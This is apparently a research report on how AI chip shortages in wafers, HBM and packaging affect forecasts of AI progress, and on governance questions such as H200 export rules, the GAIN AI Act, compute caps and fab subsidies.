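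The judgement rests partly on the idea that large AI companies can take a bigger share of the world's chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) shows how much room they have. If the largest AI supercomputer's chip count keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, the machine will need about 2 million chips in 2030. World production that year could be between 7.4 million and 144 million chips, so one machine would take 1% to 27% of the year's output.

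The bottom of that production range now looks too low. Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace Broadcom would ship 3.2 million a year, and Nvidia's sales are much larger. Power estimates also suggest that chip supply could support the largest training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects these runs to need 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030. Ten gigawatts would be 5% of Patel's 200-gigawatt ceiling on world AI chip production that year.

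The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had already made this judgement in almost the same words in January 2025, so the N3 shortage that began late that year did not prompt it. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) was more doubtful, warning that supply chains "may not be able to adapt to demand".

Taking a larger share of chips has a limit, as moving wafers does. If one company's compute grows fourfold a year while the world's supply grows 2.5-fold, its share rises 1.6-fold each year. A company starting with 10% of the supply would have 41% after three years and need more than the entire supply after five. The largest AI companies are growing at about this rate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter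 of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also found that both companies' compute grew faster than the industry's in 2025, although the leading AI companies did not yet use most of the world's AI compute.

A forecaster who expects tight supply until 2028 can leave the trend for the largest training runs roughly unchanged, because the leading companies can take chips from other buyers. The shortage should instead mean fewer chips for smaller companies and universities, and higher prices for everyone. After 2028 the trend depends more on total supply, because other buyers will have fewer chips left for the leading companies to take.

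### If AI capabilities grow in proportion to compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model to estimate how much a compute shortage would delay AI progress. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. An AI model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

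Their first equation says that the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of the algorithms A:

Y = F(A × C)

The second says that algorithms improve faster when researchers have more compute E for experiments. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find as algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. That rate can stay steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, which means that algorithms grow λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments take fixed shares of a company's research compute. The two equations then combine into one:

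growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Here ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Growth is measured in logarithms, so a fourfold increase counts as twice as much growth as a twofold increase. If ε and λ/β are constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

They estimate ε at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. With those values, fourfold annual growth in research compute multiplies the time horizon by 3.4 a year, close to the 3.3 implied by the seven-month doubling time.

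Whitfill and colleagues tested whether ε is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because models in one family share algorithms. A single value of ε explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon within the families, or 95% after they adjusted for models trained on too much or too little data for their size. But the gains seemed to level off somewhat for the largest models, and two families are not much evidence. The match with the seven-month doubling is also weaker support than it looks, since many combinations of values would produce it.

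One forecast is based on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. In that forecast, AI that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the old trend suggests. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If compute growth halves at the start of 2028, the time left to each milestone doubles, so one that was a year away arrives a year late and one that was seven years away arrives seven years late. If the levelling off in the test is real, the delays are longer still, and the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven.

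The seven-year figure is a poor guide to the N3 shortage. OpenAI's projected slowdown comes from its spending plans and is permanent in the model, while a wafer shortage should ease as new fabs increase production. Suppose tight supply holds a company's compute growth to 2.5-fold a year throughout 2027 and 2028, when it would otherwise have been fourfold. In the model, the company's time horizon then doubles every ten to eleven months instead of every seven. By the end of 2028, the company is about eight months behind where it would have been, and the delay stops growing once compute growth recovers.

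The same reasoning applies to a rule considered by Larsen and Dean (2026) in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, under which AI companies may spend only 15% of their compute on making their models more capable. They estimate that the rule would delay by about a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI research itself. In their example, a company starts at 64%, so the rule cuts this research compute by a factor of about four, which is one year's growth for a company whose compute grows fourfold a year. This estimate seems to conflict with Whitfill and colleagues only if a single cut, which causes a one-time delay, is treated like slower growth, which adds to the delay every year it lasts.

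### Inference capacity has grown faster than compute

Companies also need chips for inference, or running finished models for users. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while computing power measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

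The difference comes mostly from newer chips with better memory and faster connections between chips. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, counts both alongside raw speed. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains that each stage of inference takes roughly as long as the slower of two jobs: doing the arithmetic and moving data in and out of memory. When a model reads a prompt, arithmetic is usually the slower job. When it writes an answer, it produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each one it has to read its weights and its record of the conversation from memory. Faster memory therefore speeds up writing even if the chip's arithmetic is no faster.

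Demand may still be growing faster than this. In the same analysis, published in May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that inference capacity for a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand for tokens about tenfold. It also estimated that at the end of 2025, Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could have produced 500 million to 20 billion tokens a second running Kimi K2.6, a large open model. The low figure is for the very long requests common in agent work, and the high figure is for short requests. Epoch AI put potential demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second.

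For short requests, capacity was at least five times demand. At the estimated growth rates, that margin would disappear in about a year and a half. For the longest requests, demand could already have exceeded what the Blackwells could supply. With Li's later figure of 4.6-fold growth, the margin would still shrink, but more slowly, and Li expects that growth to slow. The demand estimates are rough because they come from token counts at companies such as Google and from how heavily some software engineers use AI. Efficient small models are also improving quickly, so many users could switch to them. Epoch AI expects the largest models to become more expensive while ordinary users move to smaller ones.

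A forecaster who expects tight supply until 2028 should therefore forecast AI use separately from the number of chips, because use can grow much faster than wafer output, even as access to the largest models gets more expensive. But some of the recent gain came from more and faster memory, which is also scarce. If HBM is the limit, inference capacity could be more constrained than one would estimate from counts of wafers or operations.

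### How far better algorithms can make up for fewer chips

Algorithmic progress lets a company train an equally good model with less compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that it cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5 each year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 37.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. He disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of them were among the most capable models available. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

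About 29,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, assuming each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and training achieves 40% of that. Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 had the computing power of 2 million H100s, or about 70 times as much.

Anthropic could still use more chips. Vladimir Nesov, replying in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), pointed out that the statement covers most of the year's models and that the largest could have used more. Companies also need chips for experiments and inference, not just final training runs. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If algorithmic progress comes from experiments, a chip shortage slows that progress too.

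METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the proportional model. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

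In Whitfill and colleagues' model, capabilities can grow twice as fast only if the growth rate of research compute doubles, for example from fourfold to sixteenfold a year. Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic's spending show no sign of such a jump. Either research labour matters more than it does in the model, or the acceleration has another cause.

There are reasons to doubt the size of the effect. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The blogger nostalgebraist, in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, suggests that Anthropic's faster progress in late 2025 could be a delayed gain from reasoning models, with AI assistance playing little part. These models learn through reinforcement learning to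 work through problems step by step. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed when it introduced them in 2024, while Anthropic's showed a similar jump only in late 2025. METR also thinks that factors other than AI assistance probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

The effect of tight chip supply on the forecast depends a good deal on what caused the speed-up. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model. Assuming that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year, they find that halving compute growth slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI assistance could make research labour grow much faster than 1.6-fold a year. Under their formula, if compute growth starts at fourfold a year and halves just as labour growth rises to fourfold a year, the time horizon's growth slows by only about 15%. If METR is right about AI assistance, tight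 chip supply until 2028 may delay AI progress by much less than the eight months calculated above. If nostalgebraist is right that the speed-up was a one-off, eight months is a more reasonable guess.

Some algorithmic gains also depend on having more compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. If many methods work this way, part of what looks like algorithmic progress came from larger runs, and that progress would slow if runs stopped growing. Davidson thinks this effect is small, given how AI companies probably measure their progress.

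Forecasters may also find it harder to tell which view is right. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

### Signs that the limit is easing

As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) still described demand for AI chips as greater than supply. When supply catches up, wait times and prices should fall, but they would also fall if AI companies ran out of money, so a forecaster has to look at chip quantities as well.

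| What to watch | If supply is catching up | If demand is weakening |
|---|---|---|
| Total accelerator shipments | Grow faster | Slow down |
| Rent for an older GPU | Falls while new GPUs sell out | Falls while new GPUs go unsold |
| N3 wafers | Phone and processor makers can get more, and AI chips do too | AI designers cancel or delay orders |
| Tokens from the largest models | Cheaper, with looser usage limits and rising use | Cheaper, with flat or falling use |
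| TSMC's spending and tool orders | Stay high | Fall or move to later years |

An increase in one company's shipments is weak evidence that overall chip supply has eased. Josh You estimates that Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026 and that their total computing power doubled. This looks like a large improvement for Google, which had struggled to get enough TPUs. At the 13.7 TPUs per wafer implied by Chiam and colleagues' figures, the increase of about 315,000 chips would need around 23,000 N3 wafers, or less than 5% of a quarter's output. TSMC could have supplied those wafers by giving other customers slightly less.

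The timing of growth in accelerator shipments can help distinguish new capacity from reallocated capacity. Accelerators using logic chips from TSMC's next N3 fab are unlikely to reach customers before about the middle of 2027. Faster growth in shipments before then would have to come from existing fabs, better designs or wafers taken from other products. If the new fabs are running near full output at the end of 2028 and rents for older GPUs are still rising, a forecast of tight supply until 2028 will have put the end of the shortage too early.

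## What limited chip supply means for AI governance

Restrictions on who may buy accelerators have different effects in a shortage than in a glut. An accelerator sold to China leaves one fewer for buyers elsewhere if output is fixed, but not if suppliers can use spare capacity to make more.

A shortage makes an export ban more effective at widening the US lead over China. Suppose that without a ban, US companies get 80 accelerators and Chinese companies get 20. If output is fixed at 100 and US companies want more, a ban gives them all 100, and their lead grows from 60 to 100. If US companies already have the 80 they want, a ban only removes China's 20, and the lead grows to 80. In a shortage, the ban also costs the chipmaker little because other customers buy the chips, but it doesn't slow AI overall because the world's total supply of accelerators stays the same.

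### The US rule on H200 exports

Until January 2026 the United States presumed that it would refuse licences to export Nvidia's H200 to China. It now considers them case by case, under conditions set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau, known as BIS, runs US export controls. The rule took effect on 15 January and covers chips up to about the level of the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Three of its conditions concern supply. The exporter must certify that:

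- the exports will not delay any existing or new US order for the exporter's advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times
- they will not divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make chips on a similar or more advanced node for US users
- total exports of the chip to China and Macau will be at most half of what US users have received since its launch.

The diversion condition mentions only foundry capacity. TSMC's packaging lines arguably count as foundry capacity, but the memory makers' HBM lines do not. The condition on delays is broader because it applies whichever input causes the delay. The 50% limit depends on past US sales, so it allows as many exports in a shortage as in a glut.

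The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated in *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026) that the limit started at about 900,000 H200s and would at first rise by 150,000 a quarter. It equated 900,000 H200s with about two years of Chinese chip production. The production estimates it cites range from 227,400 to 606,400 chips of that class a year, so 900,000 could equal anywhere from one and a half to four years of production.

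IAPS also doubts that BIS can check the certifications. A US company whose order is late has a reason to complain, but it would have to show that exports caused the delay. BIS can't see foundries' order books, and foundries have no incentive to report how they divide their capacity. Political pressure could weaken the checks further. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to approve sales faster.

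### The GAIN AI Act

Some members of Congress wanted a stricter test. The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) would have made chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to US buyers before selling them to China and other "countries of concern". The seller would have had to advertise the chips publicly and give US buyers at least 15 business days to request them. It would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of US orders for the chip, or for comparable products that rely on a similar production process or supply. It could not expect the sale to create such a backlog, or reduce production capacity for US buyers, within a year, and would have had to certify this too.

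The test under the BIS rule is whether exports would cause a delay, but under the GAIN AI Act an existing US backlog would be enough to block the sale, whatever its cause. The bill is in effect based on the assumption that similar chips compete for the same scarce inputs.

Both tests weaken in a long shortage because they allow for normal lead times. If every buyer waits a year for a GPU, a seller can argue that a year is normal and no order is late.

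The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill, which passed 77 to 20 in October 2025, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reported that Microsoft supported the measure and that Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it. Lawmakers left it out of the final bill that December, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*.

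Congress has since turned to outright bans. In July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described a move to add three China-focused export measures to the next defence bill. The last lawmaker who had to approve the measures did so on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

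### Whether Nvidia's exports take chips from US buyers

Nvidia denies that its foreign sales deprive US customers of chips. "We never deprive American customers in order to serve the rest of the world," it said in a statement quoted in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*, which called the US chip shortage a problem that does not exist. A similar denial appears in Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025). In December 2025 Nvidia told Reuters that licensed H200 sales to China would not affect its ability to supply US customers. Reuters also reported that Nvidia had told Chinese clients it planned to add production capacity for the chip.

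Whether Nvidia is right depends on what is limiting US supply when it makes the chips.

| What limits US supply | Effect on US buyers of making more H200s for China | Side it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging or HBM | Fewer newer GPUs, because the H200 needs both | GAIN's supporters |
| N5-family wafers | One fewer Blackwell for every two H200s, by number of logic dies | GAIN's supporters |
| N3 wafers | Little, because the H200 uses a version of N4, unless TSMC would have converted those lines to N3 | Mostly Nvidia |
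| Power or buildings in the US | None until the buildings are ready | Nvidia |
| Nothing, because capacity is spare | None | Nvidia |

Opponents of the GAIN AI Act pointed to the shortage of power. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) quoted Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, who said in October 2025 that the company had not really been short of GPUs but "short the space or the power." This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's support for the bill, unless the company expected chips to become the limit later. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said around the same time that the bottleneck might be power but could at some point move to chips. By January 2026, TSMC was describing its own wafers as the bottleneck.

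Every GPU in a working data centre can be booked while Nvidia still has chips to sell. This could explain why Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on an earnings call that "everything is sold out", including H100s and H200s, and the company then said it had plenty. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says its H100 H200 GPUs are not sold out* reported the company's response and argued that both statements could not be true. But Huang may have been talking about rented GPUs, since in the same remarks he described cloud companies renting capacity from one another.

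Better evidence of competition comes from March 2026. The Standard's *Nvidia halts China bound H200 output shifts TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin* relayed a Financial Times report that Nvidia had stopped making H200s for China and moved the TSMC capacity to its Vera Rubin systems. Rubin uses N3, so the shared capacity was probably packaging, or N5 tools that TSMC could convert. If the report is right, H200s for China do compete with newer GPUs for some of TSMC's capacity, but Nvidia also put the newer product first without being legally required to. Huang then said on 17 March that Nvidia was restarting H200 production for China, according to Axios' *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China* (2026).

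The quantities are small compared with total supply. The H200 uses the same logic die as the H100, so 600,000 of them need about 14,600 wafers, less than 1% of a year's N5-family output. If about 30 H200 packages fit on a CoWoS wafer, they also need 20,000 CoWoS wafers, about 2% of TSMC's capacity in 2026. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) warned that Chinese demand would compete directly with existing customers, and estimated that demand at $40–50 billion if supply were unlimited. At $30,000 a chip, meeting all of it would take 4% to 5% of TSMC's packaging capacity.

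Many of the H200s already existed when the rule took effect, since Nvidia reportedly held about 700,000 at the end of 2025. Refusing to export a finished chip doesn't recover the wafer or memory used to make it. The refusal helps a US buyer only if that buyer wants an older model and has somewhere to install it.

China's government eventually blocked most of the trade. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, which is about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips. For now, neither country can use the chips in storage.

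In Stratechery, Ben Thompson supports selling Nvidia chips to China and letting Huawei, the Chinese technology company, buy from TSMC. He reasons that if only the United States had the most powerful AI, China would have a motive to destroy TSMC's fabs. But if TSMC's wafer supply is the limit on AI, as he argues, selling wafers to Huawei would leave fewer for other customers until TSMC builds more capacity. US companies would therefore get fewer chips in the short run, though Thompson might accept this in exchange for a lower risk of war.

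### Whether a shortage buys time for safety work

A shortage of chips could give researchers and governments longer to prepare for more capable AI. By the earlier calculation, two years of tight supply could delay an AI company by about eight months, which is long enough to finish some safety research or pass a law. Fewer chips would also limit how many copies of a capable model companies could run at once.

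The supply chain also depends on a handful of companies, so a government could ask them how much AI compute the world is adding. But the H200 rule shows that governments don't yet have this information, even when their own rules depend on it.

The main weakness of the case is that nobody limited chip supply for the sake of safety. TSMC and its suppliers budget for expected sales, so the shortage could end as new fabs open between 2027 and 2029, whether or not AI governance is ready.

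The end of the shortage could also bring unusually fast growth. If world AI compute would normally grow 2.5-fold a year but grows only 1.8-fold for two years, it would have to grow 4.8-fold in the third year to return to its old path. A complete recovery would probably take longer, because new fabs reach full output gradually. Even so, the rapid growth would come after the delay, when AI systems are more capable and time to prepare is more valuable.

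A shortage also does least to slow the companies training the most capable models, although slowing them would do more for safety than slowing others. These companies can outbid other buyers for the chips that Nvidia secured early, while university researchers, including those who study safety, find chips harder to get. Having fewer companies at the frontier might make regulation easier, but it also gives those companies more power.

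### Fewer chips and better algorithms

AI companies that can't buy enough chips have more reason to find algorithms that need less compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) looked at how much compute it had taken to discover such algorithms in the past. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

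The study lists 36 innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used in pretraining, the main stage of training a language model. For each one, Barnett used the original paper, where it gave enough detail, to estimate the total number of operations in the experiments and the speed of the hardware. He then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under various caps.

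Even very strict compute caps would have ruled out only about half of the algorithmic innovations Barnett studied. One cap would have limited researchers to eight H100s, and another would have limited their experiments to the number of operations used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

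A cap on operations and a cap on hardware block different research. "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer design behind today's language models, used one machine with eight GPUs much slower than an H100. Testing ZeRO, a method for sharing the memory needed in training among many GPUs, took a negligible number of operations but required hardware about as fast as 50 H100s. A limit of eight H100s would therefore have blocked ZeRO, even though a limit on operations would have allowed it.

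Innovations are requiring more computing power. Among those that took a significant number of operations, the operation count grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold a year. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level might slow progress, but a market shortage would leave every leading AI company with far more than 1,000.

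The study probably understates the compute researchers used, because it counts only the experiments in published papers and leaves out failed attempts. It also excludes closed models and everything after pretraining. But researchers under a compute cap would probably waste less and look for ideas that take less compute to test.

Barnett measured the size of successful experiments, not how many experiments researchers had to run to find them. His result therefore does not necessarily conflict with the model of Whitfill and colleagues, in which less compute for experiments means slower algorithmic progress. A team with eight H100s could have tested many of the successful ideas, but only a few at a time. A chip shortage could therefore slow the search for better algorithms without making many of them impossible to find.

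Companies also keep their more efficient algorithms after the shortage ends. At the threefold yearly improvement that Barnett cites, a company could match a two-year-old model with about a ninth of the compute. A law that applied only to models trained above a compute threshold would then miss models as capable as those it was written to cover.

### What a deliberate limit would need

Barnett describes two ways for governments to limit compute on purpose. They could give each developer a budget of operations, for example 10²¹ a month, and enforce it through central cloud services or counters built into the chips. Or they could limit how much AI hardware each developer may own, using a central registry of chips and a way to verify where each chip is. Larsen and Dean consider a rule that would instead limit how a company divides its compute.

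Besides governing how companies use accelerators, governments could agree to cap how many the world makes. They would first have to choose what to count. Accelerators use nearly all HBM and advanced packaging, so these are more promising to count than fabs or leading-edge wafers. TSMC can raise output a good deal without opening new fabs, and many leading-edge wafers go into other products. Inspectors would still have to follow packaging as it spreads from TSMC to Intel, ASE and Amkor.

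The countries that host the supply chain, including Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States, would also need to take part in a cap. China makes far fewer AI chips, but if it stayed outside the agreement, a cap on everyone else would raise its share of production. Members would need a way to inspect each other's factories, penalties for cheating, a rule for dividing the permitted chips and conditions for raising the limit. The cap wouldn't affect accelerators already in use, so governments worried about those would also need a registry of them.

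A market shortage reduces the number of new chips, but those chips go to whoever ordered early or pays most, whatever they plan to do with them. Its one advantage for governance is that it needs no agreement. A shortage could be a good time to start monitoring, because a cap set slightly above what suppliers can make would cost them nothing at first. Governments could then test their counting and inspections before the cap began to restrict production.

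### Terafab and subsidies for fabs

Chip buyers and TSMC are trying to end the shortage. Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, could add capacity, and TSMC was still in talks about using it in October 2026. 张 reported that Wei said that month that TSMC had sent a team to assess Texas as a site for more of its own fabs. Over the next few years, TSMC plans to build 13 more advanced chipmaking and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad.

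If Musk's companies bore the risk of Terafab sitting idle, TSMC's caution would no longer limit that part of the chip supply, but construction time and the supply of EUV machines still would. A fab started at the end of 2026 would begin production in 2028 or 2029 and reach full output between 2029 and 2031. Unless ASML made more EUV machines, any that went to Terafab would leave fewer for other fabs.

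Who runs the factory affects how easily its chips can be monitored. If TSMC does, as Wei insists, governments still have one main company to watch. If Musk's companies learn to make leading-edge chips themselves, they would control the supply for training their own AI models, and outsiders would find it harder to count the chips.

Governments that subsidise fabs are helping to end the chip shortage. The United States has supported TSMC's Arizona fabs under the CHIPS Act of 2022, partly to depend less on Taiwan. If a government also wanted AI to advance more slowly, such subsidies would work against that goal, because the shortage is one of the things slowing AI down.

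Reducing dependence on Taiwan conflicts less with limiting chip supply if a subsidy changes where TSMC builds without changing how much it builds. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026, or about $3.5 billion, and by 3 to 4 points in the next few years. A subsidy that covered only this extra cost could move fabs out of Taiwan without giving TSMC much reason to expand faster. A subsidy that covered the losses from an idle fab would encourage TSMC to build more. Thompson's remedy, a strong rival to TSMC, would both reduce dependence on Taiwan and increase the supply of chips.

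A government that subsidizes a foundry could also require it to report regularly how many wafers it makes for each customer. BIS needs that information to judge whether an H200 sale diverts foundry capacity, and any agreement to limit chip production would need it too.
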